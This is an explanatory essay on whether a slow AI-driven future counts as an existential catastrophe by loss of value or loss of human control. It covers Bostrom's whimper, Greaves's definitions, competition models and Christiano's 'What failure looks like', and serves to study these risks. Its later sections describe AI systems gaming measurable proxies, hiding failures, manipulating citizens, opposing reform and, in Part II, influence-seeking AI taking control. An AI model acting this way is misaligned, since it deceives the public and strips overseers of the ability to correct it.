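# Loss of human influence or loss of value: what makes a slow AI future an existential catastrophe

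## What is a whimper, and what might be lost in one?

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. Human extinction is the obvious case. Philosophers who work on the subject also count slower cases, in which civilisation carries on and there is no clear moment when things went wrong. Some AI researchers now think advanced AI could cause a slow catastrophe like this. Accounts differ over whether the catastrophe is that the world gradually loses what makes it valuable or that humans gradually lose their influence over where society goes. The two losses may well come together, but they don't have to, so whether a given AI future counts as a catastrophe can depend on which loss is the test.

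The account in terms of value is the older one. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (one person, a locality, or all of humankind and its successors) and by intensity. He called the most intense risks terminal, meaning that the victims either die or suffer damage that radically and irreversibly reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. A lifetime prison sentence is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade as endurable rather than terminal, although it would be extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

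Prison and enslavement are losses of freedom, so one might expect loss of control to count as a harm in its own right. Bostrom's stated reason for calling them terminal is what they do to the victims' prospects of a life they would want. (Self-government may be part of such a life, which is one way in which the two accounts could meet.)

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four categories, and took "bang" and "whimper" from the last lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men".

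- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or by design. For example, someone releases self-replicating microscopic robots that eat the biosphere.
- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings, far more capable and longer-lived than people today, that humans might one day become. A world government that suppresses technological progress for good would cause a crunch.
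- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity does arrive, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom's first example is a single human mind, copied onto a computer, that makes itself superintelligent and remakes the world to suit its own preferences.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then develops in a direction that "leads gradually but irrevocably" to one of two ends. Either the things we value disappear completely, or they survive only to "a minuscule degree of what could have been achieved". The main example is evolutionary: competition slowly weeds out the activities people care about because they don't pay.

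Shrieks and whimpers differ mostly in timing. The world of a shriek is limited as soon as it forms, whereas the world of a whimper deteriorates afterward.

### The parts of the whimper definition

The first element, a posthuman civilisation, places the whimper after an enormous technological success, whereas the worry about slow AI failure is often that AI might gradually spoil the society of the next few decades. Such a failure among ordinary humans would be a whimper in the 2002 sense only if the AI systems counted as a form of posthumanity. Bostrom seems to have allowed for that. He remarked in a footnote that a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely would have to be quite limited not to count as posthumanity itself, and that if it did count, the case would be a shriek. (The footnote doubts whether the case is a "whimper", but it is attached to the list of crunches and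 its reasoning fits a crunch, so the word may be a slip.) Machine intelligences also appear among the inhabitants of the posthuman world in his sketch of the evolutionary whimper, so a whimper can happen without humans in their present form.

The definition sets no rate for "gradually", and "irrevocably" is harder to apply than it looks. Bostrom thought that near-term choices might put civilisation on a track that leads inevitably to a whimper, and that the only feasible way to avoid one may be never to start down that track. If so, the outcome could be settled long before anyone notices a loss.

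In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. They placed the worst of the damage at the takeover rather than the eruption. If humanity had a slight chance of escape, the loss would not be strictly permanent, but people would have the same reasons to avoid such a regime. They therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Under this definition, a disaster can be an existential catastrophe even if there is a small chance of recovery.

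The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, worked this idea out more exactly. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future on the evidence available before C, X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The formula counts an event as catastrophic if it would destroy a large part of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α, but says 50% would also be reasonable. The "if" concerns what C would cause, not what C would be evidence of. Suppose a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, and the public finds out years later. On this definition, the catastrophe is the takeover, not the discovery. Similarly, people may not notice what they have lost in a whimper until some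 time after they lost it.

A slow process is hard to fit to a definition built around single events. If the slide is certain once it has begun, expected value drops all at once at the start, however long the visible decline takes. But suppose each decade brings a choice that could go either way, and each time it goes badly, removing 2% of the remaining expected value. With α at one half and extinction counted as zero, no single decade is a catastrophe, but thirty-five in a row are, because 0.98 to the power 35 is about 0.49. Greaves also considers a version that uses objective chances to compare expected value at two moments and determine whether a catastrophe occurred between them. That version seems to fit whimpers better, because the two moments can be centuries apart.

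The phrase "the things we value" requires some standard of value, though who "we" refers to is a separate question. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. The same is true of whimpers, and even of bangs. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. So even extinction is on the list because of an assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing.

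The last element, the "minuscule degree", sets the benchmark, and the benchmark is what could have been achieved. The present doesn't come into it. A civilisation could therefore be richer and happier than today's and still be the end state of a whimper, if it realised only a sliver of what had been within reach. By the same reasoning, Bostrom declined to count the eventual exhaustion of the universe's resources as a whimper, since humanity could by then have realised a good part of its potential. He gave no number for "minuscule". It is plainly a stricter standard than a loss of half, though, so some futures would pass Greaves's lower threshold for catastrophe without being whimpers in the 2002 sense. (The baselines differ as well: Greaves measures the loss from what one could expect, Bostrom from what was possible.)

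This definition doesn't depend on who is in control. Humans might rule the declining civilisation throughout, or they might have handed it over or never have run it.

### Where the 2002 paper puts AI takeover

Bostrom discussed AI systems seizing power, but as bangs and shrieks rather than whimpers. One of his bangs is a "badly programmed superintelligence" whose makers give it a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One of his shrieks is a "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. In both cases the AI is so far ahead of everyone else that it can impose its goals, and there is no gradual decline.

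The second of Bostrom's two named whimpers comes closest to a slow loss of power. In the distant future, an intergalactic human civilisation meets hostile aliens with much better technology, who begin to conquer it. This is a whimper rather than a bang only because the civilisation would by then be so large that conquering it would take a long time. In this scenario, value is lost because humans lose power. Bostrom assumed the aliens were hostile, so he didn't need to ask whether conquest by kindly aliens would be catastrophic, and he didn't. He also thought the problem could safely be left to future generations, since nobody can do anything about it now. Still, in outline the scenario is closer than the evolutionary whimper to later AI stories, such as Paul Christiano's 2019 account of humans gradually losing influence to AI systems.

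Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom argued that preventing the evolutionary whimper may require coordination by a "singleton", a world with only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. He wrote that a singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A powerful AI could therefore help prevent a whimper, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a whimper consists in humans losing control.

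In a 2013 paper in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom renamed the four categories human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Whimpers were divided between the last two. Flawed realisation includes cases where civilisation reaches technological maturity in a way that dooms it to decay, for instance through competition among machine intelligences, while subsequent ruination covers those where it starts with good prospects and ruins them later. He also reworded the general definition to refer to the destruction of humanity's potential "for desirable future development". The added word "desirable" makes the appeal to value explicit, but the definition still doesn't mention control.

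### Two criteria and four combinations

A slow AI future meets the value criterion for existential catastrophe if the things worth having are lost or realised only to a tiny degree. It meets the control criterion if humans permanently lose the ability to steer their civilisation. Influence comes in degrees, and "control" here means influence strong enough to decide society's course.

Bostrom's definition of a whimper uses the value criterion, and so do the definitions by expected value. Control might enter these definitions only through the word "potential". Greaves considers a reading on which humanity's potential is the value to expect if humanity follows the best course of action open to it. Potential would then depend on what humans are still able to do, and they would have lost none of it if they could still bring about an excellent future but never would. Greaves rejects this reading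 because it leaves out many of the scenarios that worry people, such as permanent dictatorship, which are worrying because humanity would not follow anything like the best policy. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

The control criterion does have something in its favour. Two people who disagree about what makes a future good could still agree on whether humans are able to change its direction. Greaves discusses the general move of replacing evaluative language in a definition with descriptive language that picks out the important real cases, and she notes its cost: whoever makes the replacement relies on their own beliefs about values and facts, and others may not share them. Someone who adopts the control criterion as a stand-in for value is betting that in practice the two losses go together. (Someone who thinks that human self-rule matters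 for its own sake is making a different claim and needs no such bet.)

Crossing the two criteria gives four kinds of future.

| | Value kept | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | People govern themselves, use AI as a tool, and their descendants live long and varied lives. | An elected world government makes one mistaken creed permanent law and bans nearly everything worth having. |
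| Humans lose control | AI systems decide society's course, nobody can take the power back, and people flourish. | A superintelligence with faulty goals takes over and fills the world with things nobody would want. |

The two criteria give the same result for the top-left and bottom-right cells but different results for the other two, and the difference is large in practice. Bostrom's rule of thumb for moral action, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. By the value criterion, the flourishing world under AI rule is okay and the world of the mistaken creed is a disaster, while by the control criterion the reverse is true.

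Both disputed cells have precedents in this literature. Greaves writes that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by AI as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient. She adds that even takeover by non-sentient AI, with humans extinct, need not be one if that AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. These cases go further than the one in the table, where humans are still alive and doing well. For value lost under human rule, Bostrom's shrieks include a stable, intolerant world government, possibly formed by a few people who control the first superintelligence and select its goals. The control criterion is harder to apply here than to an elected government, because a handful of humans would decide everything and most of humanity would have no influence. The result depends on whether "humans"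 means some people, most people or everyone.

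## How could value disappear gradually without anyone seizing power?

Of the two futures in the table where value is lost, one has a world government in charge and the other a superintelligence. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper can happen without anyone in charge. Many independent agents compete for resources, and those that put everything into growth end up with most of the resources.

Bostrom outlined the argument in eleven steps in an appendix to the 2002 paper, calling it a "suggestive narrative" rather than a proof, and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued only that evolution could go this way, against the view that it will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far led to minds, language and reason. Even a reliable trend can stop, and this one may owe a lot to luck, since only planets where evolution went well have anyone to look back on it.

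### From competition to lost value

Suppose the posthuman population consists of uploads (human minds copied onto computers) and machine intelligences. Some spend part of what they own on things they enjoy or admire but that don't make them more productive. Bostrom called these agents "hobbyists" in 2002 and "eudaemonic agents" in 2004. Others put everything they own into growth. If offspring resemble their parents, the growth-only agents will make up a larger share of each new generation.

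Among humans this process is too slow to notice. Generations are at least fifteen years apart, and most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. The world economy has long grown faster than the population, so average income has risen, but Bostrom thought this might be a passing phase. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so a population of uploads might double in days, faster than any economy could grow. Without limits on copying, average income would fall toward subsistence, where nobody can afford a hobby. Agents who saw this coming might give up their hobbies in advance, so hobbies could disappear well before the agents who had them died out.

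Play evolved, presumably because it helped our ancestors survive. But the activities that help future agents survive may be ones that nobody today would think worthwhile, and they may not involve consciousness.

In the 2004 paper, Bostrom described two ways this could turn out. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules, such as those for arithmetic, language or decision-making, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm does better than one that does its own. The same then becomes true of putting thoughts into words, and eventually of deciding how to live. Uploads that keep most of these functions for themselves gradually lose out. The resulting economy might contain single modules and vast colonies of modules, but nothing like a human mind. If none of these were conscious,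 the society would be rich and technologically advanced, but nobody would be there to benefit.

Bostrom was explicit that in this scenario it would have been fine for machines to replace biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered. He also allowed that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because modules may have to fit together closely to work well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives another reason to doubt the scenario in the talk *Can goodness compete?*. If any agent that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also making the agent stupid. Carlsmith regards this as an open question, which seems right given how little anyone understands consciousness.

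In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but their lives contain almost nothing of value. Repetitive work aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output maximises fitness. Humour, love, art, friendship and sport have disappeared because they no longer increase fitness.

Bostrom was sceptical that these activities would survive as display. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can grow one, and poets and dancers might advertise their fitness in the same way. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads may reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also need less effort to verify its fitness than a performance would take. And some expensive displays, such as the ceremonial destruction of wealth, have little value in themselves.

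Constant work may not be joyless, however. Bostrom came back to this in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), a passage of his book *Superintelligence*. The relevant question is whether the typical uploaded worker would suffer or enjoy the work, and he warned readers not to judge this by how they themselves would feel if they had to work all the time and never saw their loved ones again. A population of contented workers would still lack most of what Bostrom listed as giving life meaning, but that would be a much less bad outcome than a population of miserable ones.

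### How a small difference adds up

Suppose one lineage of agents grows 10% each period. Another grows only 9%, because it spends the difference on what it values. The spending lineage starts with 99% of all resources. After t periods, the ratio of its holdings to its rival's is

99 × (1.09 / 1.10)^t

After 250 periods, the spending lineage still has about 91% of everything. Its share falls to half after about 503 periods and to 1% after about 1,006. The decline to 1% takes about a thousand years if a period is a year, but less than three years if a period is a day, which is within the range Bostrom considered for uploads.

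By the end of the example, the spending lineage owns more than 10^37 times what it started with, and it spends more on what it values in every period than in the one before. Its loss is relative, meaning that its share shrinks. Bostrom distinguished this from absolute loss, in which a group's possessions shrink until it dies out. In 2002 he wrote that relative loss might or might not be a whimper, depending on how much potential was lost. By 2004 he called it a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents never declined in number.

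Whether the spending lineage's falling share is a loss depends on what the rival's growth displaces. If the rival used only resources that the spending lineage could never have reached, no value would be lost. Bostrom noted that growth-only agents could be beneficial on balance if they added enough to the total. But growth of 10% a period can't go on for a thousand periods in the real world. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light would add resources only in proportion to a power of time, which exponential growth soon overtakes. Once the two lineages are competing for the same stars, the faster one takes resources that the other could have used.

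How much the spending lineage then loses depends on how well property rights are enforced. With perfect enforcement, it keeps what it already has and loses only the chance of more. With poor enforcement, the richer lineage can take the rest, by force or by getting governments to pass favourable laws.

### The colonisation race

Property rights are weakest where nobody owns anything yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a wave of colonists spreading between "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, grows a colony and launches new seeds toward oases further out. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a prior claim against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

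Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T the time between them, and G the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to reach the next distance. Colonists at the very front of the wave end up with the strategy that maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or more. If colonies at the front could more than replace themselves, some could trade a little of that growth for speed by leaving sooner or flying further. Their descendants would become the new front, and this would continue until G fell to 1. On average, then, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony, however rich the oasis was.

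In the model, this result follows even if nobody wants it, as long as colonists' values vary enough, colonies are free to act on them, and the process runs for long enough. Any colony at the front that stays longer to enjoy its oasis falls behind. Most of the colonised volume eventually lies far behind the front, but Hanson expected very few colonists to remain there, and those few to be in a hurry to catch up. In his model, colonists could waste resources both by burning them for speed and by leaving large regions full of them unused.

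The result depends on its assumptions. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. If ships could cross very long distances in one trip, there would be few generations, and the values of those who launched the first ships would matter more. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson made the colonists' character depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

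### Can agents who care about value compete?

The spending lineage in the example falls behind because it spends as it grows. It could instead delay its spending and match its rival's 10% growth. It would then keep its 99% share and, after 1,006 periods, own about 9,800 times as much as it would have otherwise.

This is the main objection to the evolutionary whimper. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) put it in general form in *Why might the future be good?* Any agent that cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself now, whatever it ultimately wants. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will first expand as fast as their rival, to keep the rival from taking over, and make people happy afterwards. On this view, evolution selects for patience rather than selfishness, and the people with the most influence in a thousand years will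 be those who care today about what happens then. Christiano thought that people's long-term preferences are mostly altruistic, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

Christiano argues that evolution built a direct drive to multiply into so many creatures because animals, including humans, are bad at working backwards from distant goals. Values also change between generations. Parents can't copy theirs into their children, and a charitable foundation's values drift toward those of the people it can hire. Machines that plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly would avoid both problems.

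The argument works only if such agents exist before competition has done much damage. A commenter on the post asked whether the first agents with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against rivals with other designs. Christiano conceded that he hadn't addressed how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle the problem, but said he meant that this was more than 50% likely, not 90%. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes each of his premises: that people who care about the long term will have outsized influence, that they will share his values, and that a future shaped by such people would be good. It argues for deep uncertainty about the future rather than pessimism.

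Bostrom had already considered a market version of the objection in 2004, in which eudaemonic agents invest now and consume later. He gave three reasons to doubt that it would work. First, more productive agents might steal the savings. Second, the savers' values might change while they waited, or their children might not share them. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, so a million agents might all want it to exist in the distant future, while each reasons that its own contribution makes no difference and spends its money on something else. Patient altruists face this third problem too, since each can hope that the others will save.

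Hanson's view in his 2021 blog post *On Evolved Values* is closer to Christiano's than one might expect. He wrote that people may choose to spend what they have on the values they hold now, but must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. This description fits the 9% lineage. People who spend this way choose to give less weight to the future, and an agent who made the opposite choice wouldn't decline for that reason.

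To assess whether patience is enough, Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is that rivals may get stuck in an arms race or a wasteful colonisation race even though all of them would prefer to slow down. He is fairly optimistic that better ways of making binding commitments could help them do so. The second, harder problem is that good values may carry a built-in competitive disadvantage that no agreement would remove. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they carry no such disadvantage, because agents with good values can copy, or "steal", whatever strategy their rivals use. On this assumption, a utilitarian can compete exactly as a paperclip maximiser does until it is time to build what they value.

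Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy would let a colonist reach the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximiser wants to do that, because each wants to use the galaxy for something, and they could agree not to burn it. The locust would burn it and can't be bargained with, because burning galaxies is what it wants. Patience doesn't help against the locust, because a patient agent could copy it only by destroying the galaxies it was waiting to use.

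Agents with good values also have more ordinary disadvantages. An agent that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that is willing to. If the most competitive strategy involves a great deal of suffering, a good agent that adopts it causes some of the harm it wanted to prevent. An agent that must protect frail biological humans has a weakness that its rivals lack, and an agent that wants to keep its values from drifting must spend resources on this that an indifferent rival can use elsewhere.

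It is hard to say how much weight these cases deserve. Carlsmith admitted that the locust is a slightly unfair example, since he could pick whichever value system would beat good values, and actual competition may never produce it. He also pointed out that there is gradual pressure toward it, because agents that come to want power for its own sake may do better than those that want it as a means.

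How much locusts could take also depends on physics. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, locusts can't take what others have saved. One commenter on the talk thought this about 80% likely, and guessed that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith was wary of such confidence about warfare in space. A 20% loss would fall well short of a whimper and of either of Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe.

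The length of the race matters for similar reasons. Only a finite part of the universe seems to be within reach, so the colonisation race must end. If the patient lineage in the example gave up only a hundredth of a percentage point of growth, rather than a full point, its share would take about 101,000 periods to fall from 99% to 1%, and the race might be over by then. Christiano's argument therefore seems to defeat the simple version of the evolutionary whimper, in which competition erodes value just because pursuing it slows growth. The argument is strongest for agents that can postpone what they value with little loss, keep their goals intact while they wait, and hold on to their gains afterwards. It is weakest for a value like not causing suffering, which nobody can put off until the competition is over.

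### A single power as the remedy

If the evolutionary whimper is the default outcome, Bostrom saw only two possible ways to avoid it. The first is to stop growth-only agents from ever arising, which he thought hopeless as a main strategy. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but agents also change as they learn, enhance themselves and combine with others, and a society that banned all this would stagnate. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply if they could.

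The other is to change the incentives by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Agents would still outsource the tasks where it helped most, but a life with hobbies would remain viable. No local government could keep this up, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it. The policy therefore needs a singleton, a single world power with no rivals.

Such an order might arise without a plan. If agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, a long struggle might end with one winning coalition that included some eudaemonic members, who would then be safe. Bostrom considered that a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton. Carlsmith's response to the locust problem is a similar remedy. He thinks the best futures would probably require competition to be constrained a good deal, such as by a ban on creating agents with locust-like values and perhaps by limits on reproduction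 or military build-up. He finds this frightening because real attempts might bring totalitarian rule, stagnation or an end to experiment.

A singleton need not intrude much on daily life. Bostrom's 2002 examples were a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence, and he later added an alliance of leading powers, a world dictatorship and even a shared moral code that enforces itself. Any of these might preserve value, but they would affect human control very differently. Nobody decides where civilisation goes under unregulated competition, so a democratic singleton could give humanity control that it previously lacked. A dictatorship or a superintelligence could prevent the same whimper by taking control from most humans or from all of them. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton might also raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, which would be a shriek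 in his classification. Even a democratic singleton would limit human control. To be stable, it must prevent any internal challenge from overturning its constitution, so later generations could not vote to abolish the arrangement that protects them.

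## How did AI stories come to describe a whimper as humans losing influence?

Bostrom's evolutionary whimper takes place in a posthuman future, and he defined it by what happens to the things we value, regardless of who is in charge. Seventeen years later, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) used the phrase "going out with a whimper" for a failure that could begin with today's companies and governments. In this scenario, society hands more and more of its work to AI systems and slowly loses the ability to influence where it is going. Christiano didn't mention Bostrom's paper, and may simply have had the Eliot poem in mind.

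Christiano wanted to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Part I of his story, the whimper, is about AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure. Part II, the bang, is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Both parts assume that people have failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. (Christiano didn't think this was the likeliest outcome. In the discussion under the post, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.)

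### Getting what you measure

A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for actions that lead to the vote. Trial and error is much less useful to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether an attempt has succeeded. The friend has to understand why the help should lead to a good outcome.

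Christiano also notes that reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and that raising reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping someone live a good life. He draws the same contrast between wealth on paper and effective control over resources, so control is one of the things people could lose while the figures they look at keep improving.

Institutions already favour measurable goals. Machine learning would strengthen this tendency, because it works by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping those that score well. People would direct AI systems with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people want. A proxy works as long as the easiest way to improve the measurement is to improve what it stands for. As the systems get better at finding other ways, the measurement improves without people getting more of what they want.

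Christiano's example of law enforcement shows how this could happen. A police force uses AI systems to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. It might make real progress at first, because preventing crime improves both figures. Eventually, the systems get better figures by creating a false sense of security, hiding failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing or manipulating citizens. The figures look good throughout, and because the systems hide failures, the public loses the evidence it would need to notice the problem.

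Something similar has happened without AI. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. The figures affected officers' pay and promotion, so officers under-reported crime and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders. According to a podcast Clarke cites, reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that it was really down about 40%. People did eventually discover the misreporting.

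Clarke thought that tampering by AI systems might be harder to catch, because machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that these systems are much easier to interpret than human brains, so replacing employees one at a time wouldn't necessarily make an institution more opaque. Clarke agreed that one-at-a-time replacement was closer to Christiano's story than replacing whole institutions. But he said that an institution of AI systems might be organised very differently from a human one, and that competition could push it toward a less interpretable structure.

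People in Christiano's story try to fix things, and for a while they succeed by improving the proxies and banning the worst forms of manipulation. But society becomes too complex for human reasoning to keep up, so people also need AI systems to find and repair bad proxies, and those systems pursue something measurable too. Eventually, millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, oppose large attempts at reform.

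There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people vaguely sense it, and populist movements push for reforms, most of them badly aimed. States that restrict AI fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people reasonably disagree about whether the situation is bad at all, since incomes really are rising and the purposes that AI systems serve may not look much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. The systems add to the confusion because one of the measurable goals they pursue is making society look prosperous.

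### Competition again

This story shares more than a name with the evolutionary whimper. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned Part I in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021), and Christiano replied that firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of goals. He wrote that those that pursue measurable goals are more successful, so they control a growing share of resources. The same kind of selection favoured the lineage growing at 10% over the one growing at 9%.

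Part I also weakens Christiano's own 2013 argument that patient altruists could match their rivals' growth and pursue their values later. That plan requires tools that can eventually serve altruistic ends. If AI systems can pursue only measurable goals, they may make altruists rich but be unable to spend the money well. For example, Christiano describes investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers merely manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

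### Three losses in one description

At the end of Part I, Christiano says what he means by a whimper, and he describes three losses:

- Human reasoning can no longer compete with manipulation and deception that keep improving by trial and error.
- Human control over the "levers of power" becomes less and less effective, until people have no real ability to influence society's course.
- By the time civilisation spreads through the stars, current human values are only one of many forces in the world, and not a particularly strong one.

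The first two are losses of influence. The third is about values, so it seems closer to Bostrom's definition, but it still describes how much our values affect the future rather than how good the future is. The other forces might still produce things worth having, and under Bostrom's definition that would affect whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Human reasoning's loss of influence is also relative. In his reply to Ngo, Christiano agreed that AI could improve humanity's ability to steer in many ways. But he argued that human reasoning is currently almost the only thing that steers the future, and that it will "lose out in relative terms" once other kinds of reasoning can do so too. He thought people could still benefit enormously. People might make better decisions than anyone does today and still have less say in what happens.

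The sentence about values and the use of the word "control" both complicate the claim that the whimper meant lost value in 2002 and lost control in 2019. Christiano uses the phrase "totally lose control" only in Part II. There, influence-seeking AI systems behave well as long as this gets them more influence. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, some automated systems fail, the failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. The world of Part I then quickly becomes much worse. In a quieter version, military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

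By the end of Part I of Christiano's story, people can no longer decide society's course. They still hold office and institutions still appear to answer to them, but in Part II even this stops. So the most complete loss of control comes in Part II, the bang, just as Bostrom's AI takeovers were bangs and shrieks.

The whimper might not last long. A reader complained that the post gave a false impression of a future without robot armies, and that it had misled a magazine writer in this way. Christiano replied that he did expect a robot takeover soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year, because technological change would be extremely fast by then. He called the sentence about spreading through the stars the most misleading one in Part I. He wrote that if someone has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) by 2050, it's not clear that anyone cares what happened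 in 2048 or 2049.

He had written about that short period because it was the last time people could have done something. He thought that once robots were killing people, it would be common sense to blame the earlier point when everything got out of control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reasoned in the same way about their example of a totalitarian regime. This may best explain why influence became so prominent. Someone who cares only about value still has reason to watch for the moment when people can no longer correct their course, because most of the expected value may disappear then.

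Others could easily drop that explanation when they retold the story. Clarke's summary ends with humanity having permanently lost some of its ability to steer its trajectory. Shah's newsletter summary ends with "we lose control over the future". By 2025, a paper on the subject had named the process "gradual disempowerment". Christiano seems to have treated his stories as drafts. He introduced a later one, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, as the latest in a gradually improving series, so his 2019 wording probably shouldn't be read as a careful definition.

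### What would make the loss permanent?

Clarke noticed that Part I doesn't describe AI systems directly causing human extinction. The scenario is therefore an existential risk in its own right only if it leads to lock-in, meaning that humanity gets stuck in a world worse than it could have had. A temporary failure might still make some other catastrophe more likely. He proposed five mechanisms that could cause lock-in.

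- Short-term incentives: a police chief who stops using a biased crime-prediction algorithm may see reported crime rise and lose the job. Companies and governments that refuse to use AI fall behind in the same way, even if all of them would be better off with a joint limit.
- Regulatory capture: people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government when it faced new regulation in 2019.
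- Genuine ambiguity: someone who thinks the world is going well can point to figures, while someone who thinks it is going badly may have only a vague sense that life could be better.
- Dependency and lost skills: once AI systems do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, society closes the schools that trained humans to do it. Clarke compares this to electricity. If research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, people would probably still not give it up, and trying to might destabilise society.
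- Opposition from the AI systems: taking back influence would lower the scores that the systems are trying to raise. They might therefore deceive people or change what people want, and more general systems might divide the reformers or cut funding for research into better AI.

Incentives, lobbying and ambiguity explain why people would put off a solution. Clarke uses dependency and opposition to explain why a solution might eventually become impossible. Shah also thought these two were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

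The strength of the opposition would depend on the kind of AI. Clarke imagines a police system that tries to minimise complaints before the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, because that wouldn't reduce complaints by the end of the day. A system that could plan over years and across many areas of life would be a much more serious opponent.

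Clarke then looked for precedents. Short-term incentives, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change, but climate damage is irreversible for physical reasons. Farming arguably made human life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, physical strain and a poorer diet. Communities adopted it anyway because farmers outnumbered and displaced foragers. Later generations could not return to foraging because they had too many people to feed and too few of the old skills.

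The closest precedent Clarke found was the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Māori tribes sold land for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, but the Māori as a whole were losing their land. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Trade had made the Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. Clarke concludes, in nearly the same words as Christiano, that Māori values have since been one of many influences on New Zealand's future,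 and not a particularly strong one.

This is good evidence that a people can lose influence gradually, through a series of deals that make sense to those who agree to them. It is weaker evidence that the AI systems of Part I could make such a loss permanent. The British had long-term aims and could plan a war, which made them much more like the influence-seekers of Part II than like a program that minimises complaints. Clarke called his precedents far from decisive, and suggested looking for cases where the same mechanisms were present but lock-in did not follow.

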